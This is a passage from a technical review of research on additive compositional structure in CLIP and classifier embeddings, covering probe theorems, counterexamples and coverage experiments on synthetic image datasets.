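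A stricter condition is that the colour in an image affects only the colour word in the caption, and the object only the object word, apart from a factor that is the same for all captions. The image colour vectors must then be at right angles to the caption object vectors, and the image object vectors to the caption colour vectors. Cross-factor orthogonality is a different property because it concerns vectors from the same encoder. Stretching the caption space and compensating in the image space leaves every probability unchanged, so the probabilities alone don't determine the angles between caption vectors.

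### Additive structure during training

Trager and colleagues also tested how additive structure develops during training, using a small transformer instead of CLIP. The model had 2.7 million parameters and learned to predict a third number from two others, each between 1 and 10. In two of the three experiments, the first two numbers were independent given the third. The log-odds between two possible answers are then a constant plus one term for each input number, so the theory predicts that the embeddings of the input pairs will be additive after projection onto the directions that affect the predictions. Throughout 20,000 training steps, they compared the length of the interaction terms with the length of the embeddings.

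| Experiment | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor is an input token, and the distribution factorises | roughly additive | additive |
| Factors don't match tokens, and the distribution factorises | not additive | additive |
| Each factor is an input token, but the distribution doesn't factorise | roughly additive | not additive |

The second experiment shuffled the 100 possible input pairs, so that the tokens (3, 7) might stand for the factor values (5, 1). The network could find the factors only from how the pairs predicted the third number, and the additive structure emerged during training. In the third experiment, training destroyed the additive structure present at the start.

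When captions share words, parallel edges between their embeddings are weak evidence that training produced the additive structure. "Red car" and "red bike" share a token, and an untrained transformer may embed them in a roughly additive way just because of that shared token. In 2023, Trager and colleagues found that a CLIP text encoder with random weights produced nearly parallel edges for "a photo of a red car" and similar captions, but not for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which share no words. The trained encoder produced nearly parallel edges for both sets.

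Training still improved the additive approximation for such captions, relative to the distances between them. On MIT-States, the approximation's average error was 40% of the average distance between two captions with the random encoder and 29% with the trained one. On UT-Zappos, it was 71% and 28%. The absolute error was smaller with the random encoder, but only because that encoder placed all the captions close together.

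All three transformer experiments used a tiny vocabulary and far more training examples than there were possible triples, so the network saw every input pair many times. The experiments show that additive structure can follow the distribution, but they don't test unseen combinations.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, obtained similar results with longer sequences. They ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token at each step, so no token corresponded to a single factor. Tracking the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10 in total. The trained networks used about 10, with the factors in orthogonal subspaces, although they had room for more. When the processes depended on one another, the networks still learned the separate representation first,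 although it was less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually. This suggests that transformers are biased toward representing factors separately, beyond what the data require. These networks were trained to predict the next token in synthetic data, and an image encoder trained with a contrastive loss may behave differently.

### From the model's distribution to the trained model

The independence results describe the distribution that a set of embeddings expresses, but they don't prove that training on web data produces any particular distribution. Trager and colleagues assume that a model has learned the true distribution accurately, and they acknowledge that ignoring the training process is a limitation.

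*Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) proves that models with two encoders, like CLIP, can approximate essentially any joint distribution of images and texts. The result does not cover finite data or whether training finds the right weights. A fixed number of embedding dimensions also restricts the distributions a model can express, and 768 dimensions is far fewer than the number of captions on the web. Uesaka and colleagues point out that real scores may miss the optimum because of this limited capacity, and also because the optimisation problem is not convex, so training can end at a worse solution.

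*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the embeddings themselves in a simpler setting, where word vectors are computed directly from how often words occur together. It assumes that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and that each attribute independently affects which other words occur with it. The pointwise mutual information is then a sum over attributes, and analogies such as king − man + woman = queen hold exactly. The analogies still largely held when the researchers added noise, deleted most of the words, or removed the co-occurrences of the word pairs that make up an analogy. Additive structure may therefore tolerate moderate violations of independence, at least in this model.

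Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, analysed the minimum of a contrastive loss when the image embeddings are fixed and the caption embeddings can vary freely. A photo of a labrador could have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal". At the minimum, each caption's embedding points roughly in the direction from the average of all image embeddings to the average for the images it accompanies, so the caption embeddings inherit the hierarchy of the image embeddings. For CLIP's own loss, the proof replaces CLIP's unit-length constraint with a sufficiently strong penalty on long vectors. Even if additivity passed from images to captions in the same way, this would not explain why the image embeddings are additive.

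The training procedure may also favour linear structure. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights, leads to linear representations of hidden factors in a simplified model of next-word prediction. The context embeddings are fixed in this proof, whereas CLIP trains both encoders at once.

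A low contrastive loss doesn't by itself imply additivity. For example, suppose the captions "red car", "red bike", "blue bike" and "blue car" lie at the north, east, south and west points of a circle, and each image has the same vector as its caption. The four points form a square, so the embeddings are additive. Swapping the two blue captions, together with their images, breaks additivity, because the difference between "red car" and "blue car" becomes vertical and the difference between "red bike" and "blue bike" becomes horizontal. But every image still has cosine 1 with its own caption, 0 with two others and −1 with the last, so the loss is unchanged.

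With a third dimension, the loss can fall further if the four points form a regular tetrahedron, which is not additive either. Earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues proved that such equal-angle arrangements are optimal for mutually exclusive classes under several common losses. The independence theorem doesn't contradict this, because if every image has exactly one possible caption, all the other probabilities are zero and their logarithms don't exist. The data favour the square over the tetrahedron when captions with one mistake sometimes occur and captions with two are rarer still, as in the red car example.

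Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this problem arises more generally for models of the same exponential form. If two models assign exactly the same probabilities and their embeddings span the space, an invertible linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. Such a map preserves parallelograms, so either both models are additive or neither is. If the probabilities are only nearly the same, two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss without any linear map relating their embeddings. The proof rearranges labels, much like the swap of the blue captions. The researchers also found that real image classifiers that performed about equally well had substantially different embeddings. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar embeddings.

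## Theory: whether additive embeddings are sufficient or necessary for unseen combinations

In 2025, Uselis and colleagues proved that if CLIP's embeddings are additive, a linear probe trained on a small share of the combinations can learn to recognise all of them. In 2026, they proved that, under certain conditions, probes can recognise unseen combinations only if the embeddings are additive. Both results assume a frozen encoder, so an "unseen" combination is one absent from the probe's training data, though the encoder may have been trained on it.

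### Two combinations per value

Ten colours and ten objects make 100 combinations. Suppose the probe's training data contain 20 of these, with each colour paired with two objects and each object with two colours. According to the 2025 proposition, these 20 are enough to construct a linear classifier that gets the 80 unseen combinations right. The embeddings must be exactly additive, and the vectors for the factor values must together span 2n − 1 dimensions, where n is the number of values per factor (19 dimensions for n = 10).

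The proof recovers the ideal words from the 20 known embeddings and adds them up to get the missing ones. It starts with the common vector u₀. Each colour and each object appears twice among the 20 combinations, so the colour vectors cancel in the average, as do the object vectors, and the average equals u₀. Every known combination then gives an equation such as

u(red) + u(car) = u(red car) − u₀.

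There are 20 equations for 20 unknown vectors. Uselis and colleagues treat the equations as independent, but only 19 are, because adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every object vector leaves every equation true. The zero-sum condition rules out such shifts, so the conclusion still holds.

The span condition makes it possible to separate colour from object. If the embeddings span 19 dimensions, the maximum for an additive grid of this size, then each colour has a weight vector whose inner product is 1 with every embedding of that colour and 0 with every other embedding, whatever the object. The proof describes the colour and object directions as orthogonal, but the span condition doesn't imply this and the classifier doesn't require it.

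An additive grid that spans fewer dimensions may not distinguish every combination. Suppose each embedding is a single number, where "red" and "car" each add 1 and "blue" and "bike" each subtract 1. The red bike and the blue car then have the same embedding, 0, so no classifier can tell them apart.

However, the condition is stricter than necessary. If "small", "medium" and "large" are equal steps along a line, their vectors span one dimension instead of two, but a linear classifier with a suitable offset for each size can still distinguish them. Uselis and colleagues call the proposition a starting point and expect that others can relax the condition. They point out that the condition must fail when a factor has too many values, because a space has no more independent directions than dimensions. In CLIP's 768 dimensions, two factors could meet the condition with up to 384 values each.

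### Which combinations the probe has to see

Seeing every value twice isn't always enough. Here are two ways to choose eight of the sixteen combinations of four colours and four objects:

| Colour | Objects in the ring layout | Objects in the block layout |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | car, bike | car, bike |
| **blue** | bike, house | car, bike |
| **green** | house, apple | house, apple |
| **yellow** | apple, car | house, apple |

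Every colour and object occurs twice in each layout. The difference is visible in a graph that has a dot for each colour and each object, and a line between two dots if the training data contain that combination. The ring layout connects all eight dots in a single ring, while the block layout splits them into two separate pieces, one with red, blue, car and bike and the other with green, yellow, house and apple.

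In the block layout, one can add any vector s to the vectors for "red" and "blue" and subtract it from those for "car" and "bike". This changes none of the eight known embeddings, because s cancels in each of them. But the predicted embedding of a red house changes by s, and that of a green car by −s. The known embeddings don't determine the offset between the two pieces, so they can't be used to compute the missing embeddings. The same ambiguity affects probes. A colour probe could separate red from green by detecting cars and bikes, and it would then misclassify a red house.

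If the drawing is in one piece, a path leads from any colour to any object, and alternately adding and subtracting the known embeddings along it gives the missing one. In the ring layout, for example, the path from red through bike and blue to house gives

u(red house) = u(red bike) − u(blue bike) + u(blue house).

The block layout meets the proposition's condition, which specifies only the number of combinations per value. With ten values per factor, five separate 2×2 blocks would also use 20 combinations, but the probe would still lack the offsets between blocks. The proof avoids this problem because Uselis and colleagues assume a particular layout. They pair value i of one factor with values i and i + 1 of the other, and the last value with the last and the first, which always produces a single ring. Their experiments use the same cyclic rule.

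Connecting 20 dots takes at least 19 lines, one fewer than a ring has, so 2n − 1 combinations can be enough. For example, they can pair one colour with all ten objects and one object with all ten colours. A grid can therefore be mostly empty, as the grid of adjectives and nouns in web captions is, and still be connected.

Real embeddings are at best roughly additive, so the layout of the known combinations affects how accurate the predictions are, even if the drawing is connected. In the ring of ten colours and ten objects, the shortest path from colour to object has nine lines for the most distant combinations. The prediction then combines nine known embeddings, and their interaction terms can add up. With one full row and one full column, every prediction combines only three known embeddings.

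### More than two factors

For k factors with n values each, the smallest number of combinations that can determine all the vectors is 1 + k(n − 1). One such set is any combination together with all those that differ from it in exactly one factor. For six factors with ten values each, this is 55 combinations out of a million.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, arrived at the same count from a different assumption. They assume that the logarithm of an image's probability, given its factor values, is a sum of one term per value, apart from a constant for each combination. This assumption is about the images, not any encoder's embeddings. In the Waterbirds dataset, the terms for a water bird on land can therefore be calculated as those for a water bird on water, minus those for a land bird on water, plus those for a land bird on land. Mahajan and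 colleagues proved that their method extends to every combination such sums can reach, and that generalising further is impossible under their assumption.

Random combinations are less efficient than chosen ones because some add nothing new. Even so, Mahajan and colleagues' bound implies that about 1,900 random draws from the million combinations above would be enough with a probability of at least 90%.

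They also tested the method by fine-tuning pretrained networks on Waterbirds with one of the four groups missing from the training data. Accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the four choices of missing group, was 43% with standard training and 79% with their classifier, which adds a score for the bird to a score for the background. The classifier's accuracy fell to 56% without the step that estimates the constant for each combination, so adding the scores was not enough by itself.

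### Ordinary training can miss the right classifier

The 2025 proposition guarantees that a suitable classifier exists and explains how to compute it. It doesn't guarantee that a probe trained in the ordinary way will find it, as these made-up embeddings show:

| | car | bike |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (0, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| **blue** | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |

Changing red to blue adds (2, 0) for both objects, so the embeddings are additive. A perfect colour probe also exists. If x and y are the two coordinates, x + 2y is 0 for both red things and 2 for both blue things.

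Researchers usually train probes by gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is −log of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct value. If some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, training tends towards the boundary with the largest margin. That boundary lies halfway between the closest points of the two classes, counting points on the line segment between two examples of a class as part of that class.

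Suppose the blue bike is missing from the training data. The closest red and blue points are then the red car at (0, 0) and the blue car at (2, 0), so the boundary is the vertical line x = 1. The blue bike has x = 0, so the probe misclassifies it as red. Predicting the blue bike's embedding from the other three and then training the probe on all four would have avoided this mistake.

The angle between the object step and the colour step causes the problem here. The step from car to bike, (−2, 1), points largely against the step from red to blue, so changing the object cancels much of the effect of changing the colour.

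### The necessity theorem

The 2026 theorem covers k factors with two values each, where each of the 2ᵏ combinations has one fixed embedding. A linear probe for each factor is trained on some of the combinations in this ordinary way, by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Uselis and colleagues consider two rules for which training sets are allowed. Under the majority rule, a training set can be any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, one more than half of them. Under the anchor rule, it consists of an anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one factor.

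| Factors | Combinations in the grid | Training set, majority rule | Training set, anchor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 513 | 11 |

The theorem has three conditions, which Uselis and colleagues call desiderata:

- Divisibility means that for every combination, there is a region of the embedding space where the probes jointly output that combination.
- Transferability means that after training on any allowed set, the probes classify every factor correctly for every combination in the grid.
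- Stability means that the probes assign the same probabilities to every input, whichever allowed set they were trained on.

Transferability implies divisibility, so the theorem needs to assume only transferability and stability. If both hold, the embeddings must be exactly additive and orthogonal across factors. With two factors they form a rectangle, and with three a right-angled box.

### How the proof works

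For example, with two colours and two objects, both rules allow the same four training sets, each of which leaves out one combination.

During training on separable data, the probe's weights keep growing and only their direction converges. The proof therefore replaces each trained probe with the maximum-margin solution, scaled so that the red and blue points closest to the decision boundary score +1 and −1.

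If we leave out the blue bike, the blue car is the only blue example, so it is the blue point closest to the colour boundary and its score is −1. Likewise, the blue bike scores −1 if we leave out the blue car, and the red car and the red bike each score +1 when they are the only red example. By stability, all four training sets lead to the same colour probe, which therefore gives every red thing exactly +1 and every blue thing exactly −1. In the same way, one object probe gives cars +1 and bikes −1. Every embedding is thus a support vector, a point on the edge of the margin.

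Let v be the vector that crosses the colour margin at right angles, from the blue edge to the red edge. When the blue bike is missing, the colour boundary lies halfway between the blue car and the closest point on the line from the red car to the red bike. Adding v to the blue car gives this closest point. If the point lies a fraction λ of the way from the red car to the red bike, adding v changes the object score from 1 to 1 − 2λ.

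When the red bike is missing, the red car is the only red example. Subtracting v from it gives a point a fraction γ of the way along the line from the blue car to the blue bike. This changes the object score from 1 to 1 − 2γ.

Since the object score is linear, adding v always changes it by the same amount, and subtracting v changes it by the opposite amount. Therefore −2λ = 2γ. Neither fraction can be negative, so both are zero. Adding v to the blue car therefore gives exactly the red car. By similar reasoning, adding v to the blue bike gives exactly the red bike, so the four embeddings form a parallelogram.

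Adding v leaves the object score unchanged, so v runs parallel to the object boundary. The step from bike to car crosses that boundary at right angles, just as v crosses the colour boundary, so the two steps are perpendicular and the parallelogram is a rectangle.

Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for any number of factors, but only under the anchor rule. The argument also works under the majority rule, because that rule allows a training set of one red combination and all 2ᵏ⁻¹ blue ones. The red combination is again the only example of its colour, and the remaining steps need little change.

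### The converse

Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse for factors with two values. If the embeddings are additive and have cross-factor orthogonality, probes trained on any allowed training set classify the whole grid correctly, and every such set produces the same probes.

This is because the vector from any point on a line between red things to any point on a line between blue things is the colour step plus some multiple of the object step. The two steps are at right angles, so by Pythagoras any nonzero object part makes the distance longer. The distance is therefore shortest between two combinations that differ only in colour, such as the red car and the blue car, and the boundary lies halfway between them.

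Each allowed training set contains at least one such pair for every factor. Under the anchor rule, the anchor and one of its neighbours form the pair. Under the majority rule, the grid splits into 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs whose members differ only in colour, so any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations must include both members of some pair.

Orthogonality between factors matters for probes trained in the ordinary way, but the 2025 proposition doesn't require it because its classifier is computed from the factor vectors. CLIP embeddings have length one, and if they were also exactly additive, their factors would automatically be orthogonal.

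For factors with more than two values, Uselis and colleagues proved a weaker result. If the embeddings are additive and the known combinations determine the factor vectors, one can reconstruct the embeddings of all combinations and fit linear probes to them, provided that linear probes can classify the full set. Probes trained in the ordinary way on only the known combinations may still fail on unseen ones.

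### How many dimensions the embeddings need

Uselis and colleagues proved that divisibility by itself requires embeddings to have at least as many dimensions as there are factors (d ≥ k). Otherwise, linear probes cannot read off all k factors in every combination. For example, three factors with two values each have eight combinations. In a plane, the boundary of each probe is a line, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one combination has no region. In general, k boundaries in fewer than k dimensions create fewer than 2ᵏ regions. Factors with more values need at least as many dimensions, because the probes must still distinguish any two values of a factor.

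For k factors, k dimensions are enough, however many values each factor has. Each factor gets its own axis, with its values placed at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The score of value j is 2jx − j², where x is the position on the axis. This equals x² − (x − j)², so it is highest for the value at x. Six factors of ten values each therefore fit into six dimensions. By contrast, scores of exactly 1 for the right value and 0 for all others, as in the 2025 proposition, take 1 + k(n − 1) = 55 dimensions.

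Trained networks don't always reach the minimum number of dimensions. In synthetic experiments, Uselis and colleagues came closest to k dimensions with a loss that makes the values of a factor compete for probability. A loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question took about 2k, and restricting the embeddings to a sphere added roughly one dimension. The datasets in this field have at most a handful of labelled factors, so CLIP's 768 dimensions are far above these limits.

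### How much depends on stability

The theorem relies heavily on transferability and stability. Without them, perfect linear probes for the whole grid don't guarantee additive embeddings, because each embedding can move within its region without changing any classification. Uselis and colleagues constructed two-factor examples in which linear probes classify everything correctly but R² is only 0.53 in two dimensions and between 0.32 and 0.83 in three. They also showed that as the number of values grows without limit, some regions can become arbitrarily thin, and the embeddings still need not approach an additive arrangement.

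A simple case is a regular tetrahedron whose corners are the embeddings of a red car, a red bike, a blue car and a blue bike. Linear probes can separate red from blue and cars from bikes, but an additive fit has an R² of only 2/3. A colour probe trained on three of the corners puts the fourth on the wrong side. Since the contrastive loss can favour a tetrahedron over a square, a model can reach a low training loss and still fail completely on the missing combination.

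The tetrahedron violates transferability as well as stability, and the published counterexamples assume only that perfect probes exist for the full grid. Neither isolates the effect of stability. For that, take a square and move one corner slightly:

| | car | bike |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| **blue** | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, −1) |

These embeddings are not additive, because changing red to blue moves the car by 2 and the bike by 2.4. But colour and object probes trained on any three of the four embeddings classify the fourth correctly, so transferability holds. It would continue to hold until the blue bike had moved to about −1.8. Only stability fails, because the colour boundary is x = 0 when training leaves out the blue bike and x = −0.2 when it leaves out the blue car. The two colour probes therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same picture.

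Transferability therefore allows small departures from additivity, but stability rules them out. The embeddings in the table are still close to additive, with an R² of about 0.996. Probes that nearly agree with one another probably imply nearly additive embeddings, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work.

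The argument for stability is that if a picture shows a cat, retraining the probe on other data shouldn't make it favour "dog". This is reasonable, but it only justifies a condition on the probe's answers. The formal condition is much stronger because it fixes the exact probabilities. The probes for the moved corner all give the right answers for the four combinations and still violate the formal condition. Without some condition of this kind, boundaries could pass very close to the embeddings, and a small change to a picture might then change its predicted label. Requiring a minimum distance from the boundary would also prevent this, while leaving the embeddings some room to depart from additivity.

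### What "requires" means in the title

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves that embeddings are additive and have cross-factor orthogonality if probes trained on every allowed set succeed on the whole grid and agree exactly in their probabilities. This result is narrower than the title, which could be read as saying that any model that recognises unseen combinations must have additive embeddings. A model that passes a test on one selection of held-out combinations has met a much weaker standard, and its embeddings may be only roughly additive or not additive at all.

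Requiring success from every allowed training set is demanding. With three factors, the majority rule allows 56 training sets of five combinations. The anchor rule allows only eight, but each has just four combinations. Web data provide only one training set, in which some combinations are common and most are missing.

The theorem also assumes that all pictures of a red car have the same embedding, and that each factor has two values. Uselis and colleagues examined pretrained encoders on datasets where many factors have more than two values, so they extended the conditions to these by analogy. The restriction to linear probes is less serious than it sounds, because if a network has a fixed nonlinear part followed by a linear layer, the nonlinear part can be counted as part of the encoder. The theorem then applies to the input of the last layer. A grid of factor values can't express which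 attribute belongs to which object, so neither the 2025 proposition nor the 2026 theorem covers binding.

Uselis and colleagues present the theorem as support for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their embedding spaces. They argue that researchers keep finding linear structure because models need it to generalise. This is plausible, but the theorem shows only that an ideal model would have the structure. Ordinary training does not enforce stability, so real models may fall well short of the ideal and still do fairly well on unseen combinations.

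Uselis and colleagues acknowledge limits of their theorem, including its worst-case form of stability, which an average over training sets might replace, and its fixed encoder. In the theorem, the embeddings stay the same while the probe's training set changes. In practice, developers usually train an encoder once, on a single dataset, and the combinations in that dataset help determine the embeddings.

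## Controlled training: how the variety of combinations shapes the embedding

Training the same network many times on different selections of combinations can show how those combinations affect the embeddings. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues did this with image classifiers, using the output of the last layer before classification as the embedding. The networks started from random weights, so they could not have seen the test combinations in earlier training.

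### The design

Each experiment has two labelled factors with n values each. Every value appears in training with k values of the other factor, so the network sees nk of the n² combinations, and the other n(n − k) are for testing. With n = 3 and k = 2, a training set of coloured handwritten digits looks like this (the colours are only an illustration):

| | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | seen | seen | unseen |
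| **green** | unseen | seen | seen |
| **blue** | seen | unseen | seen |

Other factors, such as position or background, vary freely and have no labels. For example, eight combinations with eight positions and twelve rotations give 768 different images.

The network is a ResNet-50 followed by two linear classifiers, called heads, one for each factor. Uselis and colleagues trained it for 100 passes through the data and kept the version that did best on the unseen combinations. Researchers normally avoid selecting a model on its test data, but the aim here was to give the networks the best chance of success. Selecting this way slightly inflates the networks' results, which makes their failures more convincing.

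The datasets were coloured MNIST (the digits above), dSprites, Shapes3D, PUG and FSprites, a new collection of irregular outlines. An appendix repeats the main experiments on MPI3D.

### Failures with few combinations

With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on seen combinations and much worse on unseen ones. On coloured MNIST, digit accuracy fell by about 78 points to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits.

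The layout of the grid may explain this. In training, a red digit is always 0 or 3, so a network can use redness as evidence against 6. In the test, every red digit is a 6, so a network that has learned this shortcut will do worse than one that ignores the image.

Accuracy fell unevenly across factors. In every dataset, at least one factor lost little, with these smaller losses ranging from 3 points for orientation in FSprites to 17 for object colour in Shapes3D. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) similarly found that almost no architecture generalised well to new pairings of shape and size in any dataset that had both, while some other pairs were much easier. An average over factors can therefore hide a complete failure on one of them.

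### More images or more combinations

Uselis and colleagues then increased the number of images without adding combinations, from 7,500 to 30,000 on Shapes3D and coloured MNIST, and up to 120,000 on dSprites and FSprites. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80% lower than on seen ones.

However, this experiment used n = 3 and k = 1, which makes the result less surprising. With k = 1, each colour appears with only one digit, so the colour and digit labels always change together. Nothing in the training data indicates which head should respond to colour and which to shape. If both heads learn the same rule, their answers always form a pair from the training set, such as "red" and "0". An unseen combination never matches such a pair, so at most one answer can be right, and average accuracy can't exceed 50% however many training images there are.

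The repeat on MPI3D is better evidence because it used k = 2, where the seen combinations form a connected ring. If the embeddings were additive, this would be enough to determine the missing ones, but more images still didn't help.

More combinations did help. One comparison on coloured MNIST kept the number of images at 60,000, with ten digits and ten colours:

| Combinations seen | Images per combination | ResNet-50, unseen combinations | Vision transformer, unseen combinations |
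|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 1,500 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 80 of 100 | 750 | 95.1% | 94.5% |

Doubling the number of combinations raised the ResNet's accuracy by 29 points, even though each combination had half as many images. But high coverage isn't always enough. On FSprites, where the models saw every value with 13 of its 14 partners, the ResNet reached 80.1% and the transformer only 66.0%.

Accuracy also rose with the number of values, n. In the main test, Uselis and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed and left out one partner per value (k = n − 1). The share of combinations seen then grows with n, from 67% at n = 3 to 90% at n = 10, so the test doesn't separate the effect of n from the effect of that share. But the appendix reports that accuracy also tends to rise with n when k is fixed, even though the share of combinations seen falls and guessing correctly becomes harder. A likely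 reason for the rise is that a larger grid makes it less efficient for a network to learn each combination individually.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found much the same in image generators. They trained diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, to draw a shape in a requested colour. With 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total, covering more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones, while adding images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. In further runs with about 15,000 images each, they varied the numbers of shapes and colours:

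| Average number of colours seen with each shape | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 40% |
| 4 | 59 to 100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

These generators received each factor as a separate input, whereas an image encoder has to find the factors in the pixels. The agreement between these tasks suggests that coverage matters for more than one kind of network. But Sethi and colleagues also found that, for shape and number of objects, training on 75% of the combinations instead of 25% did not improve accuracy on either factor. In most of the images, the objects touched and merged.

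In *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization*, Redhardt et al. (2025) concluded that more data and larger models are enough, provided the training distribution sufficiently covers the space of tasks. Uselis and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, but they deliberately kept the combinations fixed, whereas drawing more examples from a broad distribution usually adds new combinations.

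### Three phases

To see what changed inside the networks, Uselis and colleagues took the largest available n for each dataset and increased k. They embedded 100 images of every combination, seen and unseen, and measured three things besides the accuracy of the original heads:

- Decodability is the accuracy of new linear probes fitted on images of all combinations, including those the network had never seen.
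- R² measures how well sums of factor vectors reproduce the embeddings.
- Cross-factor orthogonality is measured by the average cosine between the vectors of one factor and those of the other, which should be near zero.

Training on few combinations produced poor embeddings. Even the new probes stayed below 80%, and the original heads did no better than chance on unseen combinations. Uselis and colleagues call the features of this phase spurious, because they depend on which values appeared together. Such features are expected on a grid of 14 values, because seeing fewer than 10% of the combinations means k = 1, where the two labels are indistinguishable in training.

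At moderate coverage, the new probes reached 100% accuracy, but the original heads classified only 60 to 80% of the unseen combinations correctly. The embeddings now contained the information about both factors, but a classifier fitted on the seen combinations couldn't reliably extract it from the unseen ones. This can happen if the embeddings represent the digit along different directions in a red 6 and a green 6, because the new probes were trained on examples of both, while the original heads were trained without any red 6s.

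At high coverage, R² rose above 0.8, the factors became nearly orthogonal, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets. The fit is far better than chance, since randomly placed embeddings would average an R² of 0.22 on an 8×8 grid and less on larger grids.

The boundaries between the phases are approximate, and the paper gives them differently in its main text and in the summary of the same section:

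| | Main text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious features | 0–10% of combinations | below 10% |
| Decodable features | 25–75% | 10–75% |
| Additive features | 75–100% | above 75% |
| Cosine between factors in the last phase | below 0.1 | below 0.2 |

The main text doesn't assign the range from 10 to 25% to any phase. It also describes additivity as beginning to emerge in the middle phase, while the summary describes that phase as lacking additivity. The measurements fit a gradual change at least as well as three distinct stages.

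The percentages may also depend on the size of the grid. Uselis and colleagues found better generalisation with more values at the same k, and Sethi and colleagues' results follow the number of partners per value quite closely. If the number of partners matters more than the percentage, a large grid might not need 75% coverage, which would make generalisation from sparse web data more plausible.

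The 2025 paper's measure of orthogonality averages signed cosines, so it can be zero even when the vectors are not orthogonal. Suppose the vectors for two colours are a and −a, and those for two objects are b and −b. Two of the four cosines then cancel the other two, and the average is zero whatever the angle between a and b. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues avoid this by averaging absolute values. The 2025 definition of R² also lacks the rescaling that they later added to guard against a dominant factor.

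### Many factors without images

The experiments above have only two labelled factors. The appendix of the 2026 paper goes up to ten, with 2 to 96 values each, but uses a much simpler setup with no images or encoder. Each combination has its own vector, which starts at a random position, and training adjusts these vectors together with the linear probes until the probes classify them correctly. For grids with more than 100,000 combinations, Uselis and colleagues used a random sample of 100,000, so they treat those measurements as estimates.

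These are the same runs that showed how many dimensions the embeddings need. They used two losses, one with competing values and one with separate yes-or-no questions, in flat space and on a sphere. R² was at least 0.7 in most settings. Vectors of different factors were closer to perpendicular than vectors of the same factor, and the average absolute cosine between factors fell as the number of factors grew.

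These runs had no unseen combinations, so they say nothing directly about generalisation. They are useful because they show that common losses can produce roughly additive embeddings even when there is no need to generalise. The mathematics of the loss suggests why. Write w for the weight vectors of the probes and P for the probabilities they assign. With competing values in flat space, each training step moves the vector for the red car in the direction

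[w(red) − Σ_c P(c)·w(c)] + [w(car) − Σ_o P(o)·w(o)],

where c runs over the colours and o over the objects. The first bracket comes from the colour probe and the second from the object probe. If the colour probabilities are the same for red cars and red bikes, the first bracket is the same for both. Each step is then itself a sum of a colour vector and an object vector. The steps add up to an additive arrangement, apart from what remains of the random start.

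The ResNet-50's two heads push its embeddings in the same way, although the network can't move each embedding independently. Some of the additivity at high coverage may therefore come from training separate linear heads on almost the whole grid.

### Whether additivity causes the generalisation

Since Uselis and colleagues chose the training combinations themselves, the experiments are good evidence that coverage affects both the structure of the embeddings and the accuracy on unseen combinations. They don't show that coverage improves accuracy by making the embeddings additive. The additive structure and the accuracy could both result from something else, such as the network learning to ignore colour when it recognises a digit.

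R² and accuracy also overlap, because R² includes the unseen combinations. If the network puts red sixes in the wrong place, both fall. The theory gives a reason to expect a causal link, but it takes the positions of the unseen combinations as given and leaves open why an encoder trained without red sixes would put them in the right place.

A better test would change the structure while keeping the training combinations fixed. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) comes close, using a model with x and y coordinates as its two factors. The researchers added penalties that push the embeddings of each coordinate towards a low-rank structure, in which combinations of a few vectors produce them all. The penalties lowered the error on unseen coordinate pairs but raised it on seen ones. This supports a causal role for structure, but low rank isn't the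 same as additivity, and the penalties may have affected the model in other ways.

Even well-separated factors can fall short if the next stage of the model trains on too few combinations. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) gave a question-answering network the true properties of the objects in a scene instead of an image embedding. The network's accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped notably when it trained on fewer combinations. The theory applies only to linear probes, and a network with many layers can learn shortcuts even from perfectly clean inputs.

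### From classifiers to CLIP

The classifiers had a correct label for every factor and a separate head to predict it, whereas CLIP has neither. CLIP's loss moves an image embedding towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so these updates are sums of factor vectors only if the caption embeddings are already additive. Uselis and colleagues describe their fixed heads as an optimistic setting compared with CLIP's use of language.

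Kempf and colleagues used CLIP itself in their experiments with object classes and picture styles. The table shows accuracy on sketches of classes that had appeared in training only in other styles. For comparison, the last row shows a model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes.

| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| none | 19.5% |
| sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 19.2% |
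| sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 27.1% |
| four other styles | 30.1% |
| four other styles, and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
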